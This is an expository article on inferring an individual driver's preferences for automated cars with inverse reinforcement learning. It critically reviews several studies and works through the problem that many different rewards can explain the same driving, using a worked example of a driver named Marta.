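Huang and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the weights. Suppose Marta had never cut in during the ten mornings. Without the penalty, the fitting would keep increasing the weight on cutting in, because only an infinite weight would give cutting in a probability of exactly zero. The penalty keeps the weight finite, but its value then depends on the size of the penalty as well as on Marta's driving.

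The recordings came from cameras over a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, between 7:50 and 8:05 am. Each vehicle was in view for 50 to 70 seconds, from which the researchers took 50 five-second segments. They used 35 of these, chosen at random, for learning and the other 15 for testing, and report only a marginal loss of accuracy in the test. But 50 five-second segments fit into 70 seconds only if they overlap heavily, so most of the test data had also been used for learning. The small loss shows that the weights fit one minute of one person's driving, but not whether they would fit the same person's driving on another day.

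A driver's preference for comfort is also hard to recover because human driving is jerkier than the smooth candidate curves, so no candidate could have matched the recorded jerk. The researchers therefore replaced each recorded trajectory with a smooth curve that had the same start and end. As a result, the weight on jerk describes the smoothed curves and misses how the driver used the pedal within each five-second trajectory.

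The method was also slow. Learning from 35 stretches took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor, and scoring 30 candidates in a new situation took about 30 seconds, six times as long as the manoeuvre. The researchers were not aiming for real-time planning, and they note that generating the candidates in parallel would make the method much faster.

### Doing without a traffic model, and without hand-made features

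Sheng and colleagues use a model-free method, which estimates the long-term value of each action from the recordings themselves, so they don't need to predict what other cars would have done. To make this possible, they reduce speed and distance to the car ahead to five levels each, and limit the driver's choices to two strengths of braking, two of acceleration, and holding steady. Each of the 25 combinations of speed and distance is a feature with its own weight, so the weights show which situations a driver seems to seek out. One driver's highest weight was for a speed of 28 to 33 metres per second at a distance of 24 to 48 metres.

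Such a map is easy to read but coarse. At 30 metres per second, a box spanning distances from 24 to 48 metres covers headways from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. The car could not use that box to tell Marta, at 0.8 seconds, from Jonas, at 1.6.

Other researchers have used a neural network to learn the reward from raw measurements, so that engineers don't have to choose the features. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) presents a method of this kind for robots whose movements are too complex to model in advance, and others have used neural networks to learn cost maps for vehicle navigation. Huang and colleagues decided against a network for personal driving styles. A network can represent rewards that a weighted sum can't, but it may work less well in new situations, and people can't read a driver's trade-offs from it, such as one unit of closeness being worth 3 seconds.

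However a system learns the reward, its designers may want to limit how the car acts on it. With Marta's weights, the planner cuts in whenever waiting would take more than about 6 seconds, and the method doesn't check whether that is safe. Sheng and colleagues designed a cruise control that follows the learned reward within a constraint on the distance to the car ahead. For a driver like Marta, the engineers' limit may then determine the gap the car keeps, rather than her weights.

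## Fitting a model to one driver

Ten mornings behind a lorry were enough to calculate two weights for Marta, but adding or removing one morning changed their size severalfold. A real reward function has more weights, and most driving contains few decisions that help to fit them. If Marta follows the same car for twenty minutes, the recording shows precisely what gap she keeps there, but almost nothing about how she merges, brakes for a cyclist or chooses when to overtake. Fitting cannot determine the weight of a feature that hardly varies in the data.

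Even for ordinary driving, there is little data on many drivers. Sheng and colleagues searched recordings from cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for stretches in which one car followed another at 65 to 155 km/h for at least 30 seconds. Of the 85 drivers they found, 36 had ten or fewer such stretches. Ten stretches can total as little as five minutes of driving.

The same person also drives differently from one trip to the next. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) had a driver follow a car through the same simulated scenario 30 times. The driver's speeds and accelerations varied widely between runs, although the car in front followed a fixed speed profile. On real trips, the weather, the driver's mood and how rushed they are also vary.

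A model fitted only to Marta's driving may therefore reflect chance events on a few trips rather than her style. Fitting the model to all drivers provides plenty of data, but the result describes an average driver, and Marta may drive very differently.

### Separate weights for each driver

Huang and colleagues, whose method scores a handful of candidate trajectories, measured how much personal weights improve on general ones. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, from the recordings of US Highway 101. They fitted separate weights to each vehicle for the personal models, using 35 five-second segments. The general model used one set of weights, fitted to 150 segments from 20 vehicles.

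Each model then predicted where a vehicle would be at the end of a five-second segment. The researchers took the model's three most probable predictions and counted only the error of the closest one. The average error was 2.07 metres with personal weights, nearly a quarter less than the 2.68 metres with general ones. Both errors are small compared with the roughly 45 to 65 metres a car covers in five seconds at the speeds on that road. Standard traffic formulas for following and lane changing had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave 4.99 metres, but these two baselines made only one prediction each rather than three.

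The comparison also favours the personal weights, because they were tested on segments that overlapped with their training segments. The general weights came from a small group of vehicles and benefited much less from such overlap.

In these tests the program also had the recorded paths of the surrounding cars, which a car on the road would have to forecast. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded paths with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres for personal weights and 2.72 metres for general ones, and the gap between the two shrank from 62 to 41 centimetres. They explain that most drivers have large weights on the risk in front and behind, which depends on where the other cars will be. Even with precise weights for Marta, a system therefore needs good forecasts to make use of them.

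The fitted weights also showed that most drivers cared a lot about keeping the risk in front and behind low, but that drivers differed in how much they cared about speed, comfort and forcing others to brake. Other people's driving is therefore useful evidence about Marta's preferences, especially while there is little data on her own driving.

### Borrowing from other drivers

One way to use that evidence is to start with the average driver and move towards Marta as her data accumulate. Statisticians call the starting point a prior. The principle is easiest to see with a single feature. In the invented group from the first section, the average headway was 1.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds between drivers. Suppose that one driver's headway also varies from trip to trip, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate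 after n trips gives the driver's own average this share of the weight, and the group's average the rest:

share = n × 0.5² / (n × 0.5² + 0.6²)

After one trip at 0.8 seconds, Marta's own data have a 41% share in the estimate of her usual headway, which is 1.39 seconds. After five trips that average 0.8 seconds, the share is 78% and the estimate is 1.02 seconds. After twenty such trips, the share is 93% and the estimate is 0.87 seconds. Dense traffic may explain one trip with a short headway, but it is unlikely to explain twenty.

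The same reasoning applies to the weights in a reward function. Huang and colleagues penalise the square of the weights, which already amounts to a prior centred on zero. With too little data, this prior pulls the estimate towards a driver with no preferences. A shared prior would be centred on the average driver's weights instead, so a new customer's car would drive normally from the start.

Sheng and colleagues borrow from other drivers more crudely, by assigning a new driver to a group. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights of 42 drivers with 11 to 60 following events each, then clustered these drivers into four groups. One group prefers high speeds and short distances. Two groups prefer speeds of 28 to 33 metres per second, one of them with a larger distance, and the last group prefers low speeds and short distances. For a new driver, the program compares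 the pattern of up to ten events with the pattern in each group and uses the average weights of the closest group.

To test this, the researchers took seven drivers with more than 60 events each and assigned each driver to a group using ten events or fewer. They then fitted weights to the driver's remaining events and checked whether these led to the same group. With fewer than six events, the assignment was right less than 60% of the time. The best result was 85.7%, or six of the seven drivers. This is promising, but with so few drivers it doesn't show that the method is reliable, since a different result for one driver would change the figure by 14 percentage points.

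The groups may also reflect traffic conditions as much as drivers. Sheng and colleagues note that people usually drive slowly and keep a short distance in heavy traffic. If Marta's first ten events all come from rush hour, she could be placed in the low-speed, short-distance group and get its style on an empty motorway. An individual prior would correct this gradually as more trips came in, but a fixed group assignment would not.

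### A range of weights for one driver

A prior improves the estimate of a driver's weights, but each driver is still assumed to have only one set. Ozkan and colleagues instead cut the recordings into three-second segments and fitted a separate set of weights to each segment, for features such as acceleration, speed relative to the car in front, and deviation from a preferred gap. They then described these sets with a probability distribution.

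The distribution has to preserve how the weights vary together. If the driver cares less about speed when she cares most about the gap, drawing the two weights independently would produce combinations she never shows. The researchers therefore used a copula, a function that joins separate distributions while keeping the dependence between them. To generate driving, the program draws a set of weights from the joint distribution and plans the best acceleration under those weights.

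The driver completed 270 runs in nine car-following scenarios. The researchers used 25 runs of each scenario for learning and five for testing, and compared the result with a model that had a single set of weights. They measured the root mean square error, an average that counts large errors more heavily.

| Model | Error in speed | Error in acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 1.88 m/s | 0.77 m/s² |
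| Distribution of weights | 1.43 m/s | 0.56 m/s² |

The distribution reduced the errors by 24% and 27%. But both figures measure the distance from the mean of the observed runs, so they do not test whether the model varies as much as the driver does, which was the reason for using a distribution. It is also hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the driver, because three seconds of driving is very little data for fitting a set of weights, and any fitting error looks like a change in the driver's priorities.

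Ozkan and colleagues want automated cars to anticipate the human drivers around them, so the variation in a driver's behaviour is useful to them. If Marta sometimes cuts in, a car in the next lane should be ready for it. A car that drives for Marta has less reason to reproduce her variation. If it drew new weights every few seconds, it could follow closely at one moment and hang back at the next, for no reason she could see.

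*Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) also learns a probability distribution, but uses it to describe what the driver tolerates. The planner has four requirements: stay in the middle of the lane, hold a target speed, keep accelerations comfortable, and keep a safe distance from other cars. The method learns from demonstrations how far the driver strays from each requirement. Someone who lets the speed drift by 10 km/h but stays within 20 centimetres of the lane centre has a wide distribution for speed and a narrow one for position. These tolerances act as weights, because a narrow one makes the planner correct even a small deviation.

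The requirements can also be personal. The safe distance is a fixed minimum plus a safety time multiplied by the speed. With a minimum of 4 metres and a safety time of one second, for example, it is about 18 metres at 50 km/h. The method sets the minimum to the median of the smallest distances in the recording. It tries safety times in steps of a hundredth of a second and keeps the one that best separates driving affected by traffic from driving that isn't. The comfort limit comes from the largest accelerations. These estimates therefore rest on a few extreme moments, which a calm commute may not contain.

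Four people each drove for 30 recorded minutes on a simulated oval track, half of the time alone and half among seven much slower cars. Both the requirements and the tolerances differed between drivers, which Menner and colleagues take as a sign that the method can tailor a planner to individual preferences. One of the four was a trained test driver who set out to use the car's full performance, so differences were to be expected. The method is attractive in practice because the learned values only affect which of the allowed plans the planner chooses, so collision avoidance stays the same for everyone.

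### Retraining the last part of a network

Weights and tolerances suit a planner with few features, but an end-to-end system has many millions of parameters, too many to fit to an hour of one person's driving. Engineers can instead train one large network on everybody's data and retrain only a small part of it for each driver, or give the network an extra input called an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the driver. MAVERIC uses an embedding for the styles it imitates.

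*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrains a small part of the model. Its benchmark, Person2Drive, contains 55 hours of driving by 50 people, who used a steering wheel and pedals in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Everyone drove the same four routes, each about a kilometre long, two of them eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 20 runs and about 66 minutes per driver. Because the routes are identical, differences between drivers can't come from the road, and the repetitions show how much each driver varies.

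To compare styles, the researchers describe each stretch of driving by the ten indicators that vary most between drivers, chosen from candidates such as time to collision, lane changes per kilometre and forward acceleration. The researchers scale the values separately for each route, so that motorway driving doesn't count as aggressive just because it is faster than driving in town.

They then compare two sets of driving, for example Marta's runs and the car's, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function called a kernel gives any two stretches a similarity, which is 1 if their indicators are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The calculation is:

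MMD² = (average similarity within Marta's runs) + (average similarity within the car's runs) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

similarity score = 1 / (1 + MMD)

If the car's runs resemble Marta's as much as her runs resemble each other, the MMD is zero and the score is 1. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.7 between them, MMD² is 0.2, MMD is about 0.45 and the score is 0.69. With a standard kernel, MMD² cannot exceed 2, so even completely different styles score about 0.41. A score of 0.69 therefore does not mean that the styles are 69% alike.

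Dong and colleagues began with an existing driving network and froze everything except the trajectory head, the final part that turns the network's picture of the scene into a planned path. They also trained a much smaller network to calculate the ten indicators from a path and a map of the surroundings. During fine-tuning, the small network measures the style of each planned path, and the training adjusts the head until that style approaches the driver's. The researchers call the small network a reward model, but unlike the reward functions that inverse reinforcement learning estimates, it contains no estimate of how much delay the driver would accept for a larger gap.

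| What is compared | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| One driver's recorded runs with each other | 0.941 |
| Recorded runs of different drivers | 0.681 |
| A driver and the original network | 0.665 |
| A driver and the network after ordinary fine-tuning on their runs | 0.676 |
| A driver and the network after style-guided fine-tuning | 0.680 |

Style-guided fine-tuning brought the car's style closer to its driver's for 84% of the drivers on one test route and 76% on the other. The improvement is statistically significant but tiny. The score rose by 0.015, about 5% of the gap between the original network's score and the score for drivers compared with themselves. After fine-tuning, the car resembled its driver about as much as a randomly chosen other driver would. This comparison is rough because the networks' scores are averages over two of the four routes, but a more exact one is unlikely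 to close such a large gap.

The researchers also trained three networks on aggressive, normal and conservative driving and assigned each driver the closest match. These networks scored between 0.61 and 0.62. Dong and colleagues conclude that such categories are too coarse, but all three networks scored below the original network, so their training may also have been flawed. In another comparison, the style-guided method scored 0.706, direct imitation 0.681 and inverse reinforcement learning 0.659, the lowest of five methods. This comparison favoured the style-guided method because the similarity score uses the same ten indicators that its fine-tuning is designed to match.

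After fine-tuning, a general score for driving quality rose from 58 to 70 on the Person2Drive routes, and the share of successful runs stayed above 98%. In the last experiment, 50 participants compared the fine-tuned car with the original. On one route 76% preferred the fine-tuned car, and on the other 72% did. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that their similarity score agrees with people's perception of driving style. But participants may have preferred the fine-tuned car because it drove better, whether or not it drove like them.

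### Matching a questionnaire to behaviour

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove the same twenty scenarios in CARLA, such as merging, overtaking, turning left across traffic and reacting to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

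The system has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. One reads the questionnaire profile, and the other reads a short stretch of driving, including the camera images and the driver's actions. Contrastive learning trains them together. For each stretch of driving, the program compares the behaviour list with every driver's profile list and calculates the probability that each profile is the right one:

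P(profile) = exp(similarity / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all profiles)

Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the program distinguishes between similar profiles. Training raises the probability of the correct profile, which pulls a driver's two lists together and pushes other drivers' profiles away. Suppose there are only two profiles, τ is 0.2, and a stretch of Marta's driving has a similarity of 0.9 to her own profile and 0.5 to Jonas's. The probability of Marta's profile is then 88%. If the two similarities were equal, it would be 50%, and training would make a larger correction.

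After this stage, the profile list serves as the embedding. The driving network takes it as input along with the camera image and the route, and uses reinforcement learning to learn small corrections to its normal speed and steering. It tries several actions in each situation, and the reward is higher the closer an action is to what the driver did.

The system learns from the recordings how people with different questionnaire answers drive, but when the car drives for someone, it uses only that person's profile from the questionnaire. The system still asks people about themselves, but it replaces questions about style, such as whether the driver enjoys danger, with questions about background and habits. It also relies on passengers to report what changes from trip to trip, such as being tired or late for work, and the car adjusts its driving.

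The advantage is that a new customer needs no recordings. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the system on 25 of the drivers and held out five. Ten evaluators compared drivers' own recordings with the car's driving and rated the resemblance from 1 to 10. The researchers also sorted the drivers into groups by their recorded driving and counted how often the car's driving fell into the right group. The rival system in the table balances speed against comfort, and the researchers derived that balance from each person's driving data.

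| Driver | In the training data | Resemblance, Drive My Way | Resemblance, rival | Routes in the right group, Drive My Way | Routes in the right group, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 8.7 | 5.1 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| D2 | Yes | 8.3 | 6.2 | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| D3 | No | 7.8 | 3.9 | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| D4 | No | 8.0 | 3.5 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

These results are much better than the rival method's, and the resemblance is nearly as good for the two new drivers as for the two familiar ones. The results don't show that asking works better than observing, because the rival method described each driver only as a balance between two goals. The count of routes also doesn't test whether the car drives like a particular person, because a car that drove exactly like somebody else in Marta's group would get a perfect score.

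The results for new drivers also depend on a link between background and behaviour that the system learned from 25 people. If the few young commuters among them happened to drive fast, a cautious young commuter would get a car that drives fast, and nothing in her profile would correct it. Recordings of her own driving would correct it, but the system doesn't use them once she is a passenger.

### A single value on a slider

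People usually can't interpret the numbers in an embedding, so a driver who finds the car too timid doesn't know which one to change. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces style to one number, from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), which the user sets with a slider.

The network learns this number from pairs of driving moments. For each pair, it should give the more aggressive moment the higher value V:

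P(A is more aggressive than B) = exp(V of A) / (exp(V of A) + exp(V of B))

If A's value is one point higher than B's, the probability is 73%. The researchers wrote a rule to rank the pairs because having people do it would take a lot of labour. The rule gives points for speed and for pressing the accelerator. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also gives points for being close to that vehicle and for moving away from the lane line. The slider therefore reflects the researchers' definition of aggressiveness, applied to recordings of people they had told to drive in different ways.

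In random simulated scenarios, the system safely completed an average of 92% of the distance, compared with 79% for a similar system that used three fixed styles. To compare the system with human driving, Liu and colleagues calculated the style value at each moment of a recorded human drive, fed those values into the system, and measured the style of the driving it produced. That style followed the human pattern more closely than the three-style system's did. But the same part of the system supplied the values and measured the result, so the test shows that the slider controls style as the system measures it, which a passenger might judge differently.

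Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single driving-style setting can seem aggressive in one place and timid in another, so users may have to keep adjusting it. Marta, who tailgates but drives slowly through crossings, would have to keep changing the setting.

### Resemblance and preference

Most tests of these methods measure how closely a model reproduces recorded driving, which is a sensible way to check whether it has learned a style from little data. But to test whether Marta wants that style, researchers would have to put her in the passenger seat and let her choose between her own style and others, all driven equally well.

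A higher score for resemblance to a driver's own driving doesn't show that the driver would prefer the ride. Suppose Marta keeps 0.8 seconds behind the car in front when she drives but would like 1.5 seconds as a passenger. A car that cut its headway from 1.5 seconds to 0.8 would score higher on every measure of resemblance that includes headway, and she would like it less.

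## Why the same driving fits several explanations

Other weights, and quite different accounts of Marta, would reproduce the same driving, so the weights that fit it may not describe what she wants. Many reward functions can have the same best plan. A driver who is bad at getting what she wants can drive exactly like someone who wants something else and is good at getting it. An unrecorded circumstance, such as being late, can also distort the weights on everything the engineers did record.

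### Many reward functions, one best drive

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem of inverse reinforcement learning and worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are infinitely many, including one that gives every drive zero points. Under that function, all drives are equally good, so whatever the driver does is optimal.

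The exponential rule of maximum entropy makes the all-zero reward testable. Under this rule, a driver who cared about nothing would choose the three options behind the lorry equally often, and Marta didn't. But ten mornings are weak evidence, because the fitted weights make her choices only about twice as probable as zero weights do. If she chose in the same proportions over a hundred mornings, the fitted weights would make her choices about a thousand times as probable as zero weights would.

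Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight, or adding the same number of points to every drive, leaves the best drive unchanged. Reward shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell attach an arbitrary number, called a potential, to every situation and add the differences to the reward:

new reward = old reward + (potential after the move) − (potential before the move)

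If later moments count as much as earlier ones and the potential equals the car's speed in metres per second, Marta gets one extra point for each metre per second she speeds up and loses one for each she slows down. These points cancel out on every trip that begins and ends with the car parked, so the best trip stays the best. An engineer who read this reward function might conclude that Marta loves accelerating and hates slowing down, and nothing in her driving would contradict that.

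Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling may alter the best policy. Even with the exponential rule, unlimited recordings still determine the reward only up to a potential of this kind, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). The lorry calculation gave a single pair of weights because we had excluded the alternatives beforehand by deciding, independently of Marta's choices, that only delay and closeness counted.

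### What a driver wants and how well she pursues it

So far Marta has pursued her aims well, apart from random lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which here means whatever process turns her wishes into actions, including all her biases and errors:

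behaviour = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the driver's behaviour, not the reward function or the planner behind it. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, even if it does so by ignoring the reward. Marta's 20-metre gap could mean that she accepts a short gap to save time and judges distances well. She might instead want a longer gap and overestimate the one she has. Or she might detest short gaps and always do the opposite of what she wants. Recordings of her driving can't rule out even this last explanation, implausible as it is.

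The usual way to dismiss such explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward that fit Marta's behaviour can be run to generate it, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are hardly longer than that minimum:

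- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces Marta's behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The reward is one point for whatever Marta does in each situation and zero for anything else, and the planner takes the most points it can get at once.
- The reward is minus one point for whatever she does, and the planner looks for the lowest score.

Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so "Marta wants to waste time and always acts against her own wishes" is about as simple as "Marta wants to save time and acts accordingly".

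Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with arguments. A full account of a person's errors would need many details, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The proofs assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely.

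A poker example shows how the same action can have two plausible explanations, with opposite aims and different beliefs. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls. If she wants the money and judges Bob's hand by the odds, calling is the right move. It is also the right move if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confident play as a sign that he has the tens. Watching her play when she knows what Bob holds would help distinguish the two explanations.

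Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone can't supply. The exponential rule is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it treats errors as random, and people also err systematically. If Marta misjudges the gap every morning, an observer using the rule will take the result as her preference. A weaker assumption would be that people seldom act against their own interests and that their errors take forms psychologists have measured.

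The theorem allows any planner, which makes the practical problem look worse than it is. Researchers can test a driver's eyesight, reaction time and judgement of distance separately from her driving, and use the results to rule out many explanations. They would still have to assume that a misjudged distance is an error rather than something she wants, but few people would dispute that.

### Three seconds or six

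Marta's choices behind the lorry implied that she would accept about 3 seconds of delay to avoid one unit of closeness. Suppose she perceives closeness at half its true value. The three options' closeness scores of 1, 2 and 4 then seem to her like 0.5, 1 and 2. To produce the same choices, her dislike of each unit she perceives must be twice as strong, 2.85 instead of 1.43. Her weight on a second of delay is 0.47, so if she perceived closeness correctly, she would accept about 6 seconds of delay (2.85 / 0.47) to avoid one unit.

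The same weights predict what she would do if she saw the gaps as they are:

| Option | Her choices now | Her choices with accurate perception |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20% | 62% |
| Wait and pass | 50% | 37% |
| Cut in | 30% | 1% |

The right figure for a car depends on its task. Another car predicting whether Marta will cut in should use 3 seconds, because she will act on what she perceives. A car that drives for her has good reason to use 6 seconds. Its sensors measure the gap correctly, and she accepted the small gap only because it seemed larger.

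There are two objections to using 6 seconds. First, if Marta also misjudges gaps from the passenger seat, a car that stays behind the lorry will seem to her to be wasting time. Second, the factor of two doesn't come from the recording. A factor of three would give 9 seconds, so a manufacturer could justify any amount of caution by assuming a large enough error. It therefore seems reasonable to use 3 seconds, subject to the car's ordinary safety limits, until somebody has measured her perception. If the measurement confirms the error, the car should use 6 seconds and tell her why.

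### Late for work

If the engineers leave out a feature that affects the driver's choices, the fitting attributes its effect to the features that remain. Suppose a new recording covers twenty mornings behind the same lorry. Marta is on time on ten and late on the other ten, but the software has no data on which. The table shows her choices and the weights that fit them, calculated as before.

| | On time | Late | All together |
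|---|---|---|---|
| Stay / wait / cut in | 5 / 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 8 / 6 |
| Weight on delay | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Weight on closeness | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| One unit of closeness is worth | 6.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s |

Marta dislikes closeness equally whether she is on time or late, and only the value of her time changes. When the software fits all twenty mornings together, it estimates her dislike of closeness at half its true strength. It also estimates a lower weight on delay than she has on either kind of morning, because the model treats the effect of lateness as indecision. A planner that picks the most probable option would wait every day, although Marta most often stays when she is on time and cuts in when she is late.

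Mixing several people's driving causes a similar problem. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) describes how a single reward function fitted to calm and aggressive drivers can end up as an arbitrary average, switch between the styles, or settle on one of them. One remedy is to assume that the recordings come from several types of driver and fit a reward function to each. This could separate two patterns in Marta's morning driving without information that lateness caused them, but the car would still have to determine which pattern applied today. Koev instead lets the designer choose which behaviour the fitting should favour, which resolves the ambiguity using the designer's preference rather than the driver's.

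A model can also leave out pressure from other drivers. If Marta speeds up whenever someone drives close behind her, a model without a feature for the car behind will represent this as a preference for speed, and an automated car using that model will go faster than she does on an empty road. Huang and colleagues include the risk from behind among their features, so their method can at least represent this reaction.

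### Driving that the driver did not choose

A person's driving also has causes other than preferences, such as habit. Marta slows down at a crossing where a cyclist once surprised her, and she may keep doing so for years after the cycle path has closed. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that she still cares about something there.

Limited skill can make a driver seem rougher or more timid than he wants to be. One who brakes late because he misjudges stopping distances produces a lot of jerk, so from the fitted weight he appears not to mind being thrown about. Another stays behind lorries because he doesn't trust himself to overtake, although he might be happy for the car to do it. A 20-metre gap may also be safer for Marta than for most people if she reacts unusually quickly, but in an automated car its safety depends on how quickly the car reacts.

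When Marta looks down at the radio, the gap to the car ahead may shrink to 12 metres before she notices and falls back. She didn't choose that gap, but it still counts towards her average. Dense traffic has a similar effect. It can make a longer gap impossible to keep, and software that doesn't account for traffic treats the longer gap as one she rejected.

The exponential rule can handle lapses that go equally often in both directions, because they largely cancel out in the averages. But inattention rarely makes a gap longer, and dense traffic never does, so their effects don't cancel out and the learned weights are wrong. More recordings of the same kind would make the estimates of these weights more precise without correcting them.

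### Choosing among rewards that fit

Two reward functions that fit equally well in one setting can lead to different driving in another. For example, suppose reward shaping adds one point for each press of the accelerator and subtracts one for each touch of the brake. In Marta's car, each press adds 1 metre per second and each touch of the brake removes it, so the points cancel out over a trip. She then hires a van with a weaker engine, which needs two presses to gain the same speed but still only one touch of the brake to lose it. Speeding up and slowing down again now earns a net point, so a planner that uses this reward may keep doing it.

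Recent theory starts from the set of all rewards that fit the evidence, called the feasible set. When this set contains more than one reward, the true reward is only partially identifiable. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence, whether a demonstration or a comparison of two drives, as a constraint, so the feasible set contains only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Most existing methods then pick an arbitrary member of the set and use it as if it were the true reward, without estimating how serious a mistake would be.

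Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss based on how the reward will be used. For each possible decision, they find the reward in the set that gives the largest loss. They then choose the decision for which this largest loss is smallest.

Suppose a perception test has shown only that Marta would accept a delay of between 3 and 6 seconds to avoid one unit of closeness. Behind the slower lorry, waiting takes 8 seconds longer than cutting in but avoids two units of closeness, which is worth 6 to 12 seconds to her. Waiting is 2 seconds worse for her than cutting in if the true figure is 3, and 4 seconds better if it is 6. Staying behind is worse than waiting at either figure. The car should therefore wait, because the most it can lose by waiting is 2 seconds, compared with 4 by cutting in.

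The smallest worst-case loss, here 2 seconds, measures how badly the evidence falls short for this decision. If the engineers can't accept that loss, they must collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee. Behind a lorry where waiting took only 4 seconds longer than cutting in, cutting in would be wrong at any figure between 3 and 6. The uncertainty could then affect only the choice between waiting and staying.

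Planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes averaging over the rewards that fit. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. The car therefore has to plan only once. If every value from 3 to 6 seconds per unit has equal weight, the average is 4.5 seconds. Two units are then worth 9 seconds, and the car waits behind the slower lorry.

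The result depends on what gets equal weight. We could instead give equal weight to every degree of misperception between none and one half. The average value of a unit would then be about 4.2 seconds, so two units would be worth about 8.3. If waiting took 8.7 seconds longer than cutting in, the car would wait under the first average but cut in under the second, although both weightings seem neutral. Lazzati and Metelli find a similar bias in the usual method, which gives equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits. This makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They construct a set of rewards in which every policy has an equal share.

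If the driver always acts optimally, the average reward is one point for the action she took in each situation she faced and zero for the others. Apart from situations she never faced, this is the same reward that Armstrong and Mindermann list among their absurd explanations. Under the exponential rule, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability, so behind the first lorry Marta's would be −1.61 for staying, −0.69 for waiting and −1.20 for cutting in. Without further assumptions, averaging leads back to copying what the driver did, and neither version assigns closeness a penalty in seconds.

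Their simulations on 10-by-10 grids confirm this. When they reversed the effect of the direction commands, the learned policy still repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible. Their algorithm gives every action the same reward in situations that an optimal driver never faced, so it would offer no guidance behind a new kind of lorry. They acknowledge that the method works only for small, finite sets of situations, and that earlier researchers found the logarithmic reward could cause errors in new environments. Marta's car can apply her trade-off to a slower lorry only because the engineers assumed that delay and closeness matter in the same way everywhere.

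### When the ambiguity is harmless

This ambiguity may not matter if the car only has to drive as Marta does. Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee for feature matching that doesn't depend on finding her actual reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, the best policy for their average reward is also best for the true one, provided the assumed link between reward and behaviour is correct. Prediction doesn't even require deciding whether her behaviour reflects her wishes or her errors. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the Occam's razor paper, points out that theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for that purpose.

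On Marta's usual commute, a car with the 3-second figure will therefore pass lorries much as she does, whether or not she misjudges the gaps. This is a strong reply, and such a resemblance is much of what manufacturers want from learned driving styles. This is also why a car can do well in tests that compare its driving with the driver's, even when the recovered weights are wrong.

The reply fails when the car faces options or vehicle behaviour that the recordings don't cover, as with the hired van. It also fails when engineers want the car to correct the driver's mistakes, because they then have to know which parts of her driving are mistakes. And it doesn't justify telling Marta, or anyone else, that the weights show what she wants or believes to be right. Even the familiar commute changes once the car takes over, because the car doesn't look down at the radio, it may brake sooner than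 Marta would, and she is now a passenger.

### Data that would narrow the explanations

More varied driving reduces the ambiguity in the reward itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, under a version of the exponential rule, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward. Demonstrations with different weights on later moments can also identify it, but researchers can't easily get a real person to change that weight. They can record Marta behind lorries of different speeds, in town and on the motorway, and in more than one vehicle. Different combinations of delay and closeness would also show whether she trades one for the other at a constant rate.

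Recording Marta in varied situations doesn't help with an error she makes in all of them. If she perceives closeness at half its true value behind every lorry, every recording will give the 3-second figure. Researchers would have to measure her perception separately, for example by asking her to estimate gaps from the driver's seat. An eye-tracking camera could identify the moments when she wasn't looking at the road, and the software could leave them out or model them separately.

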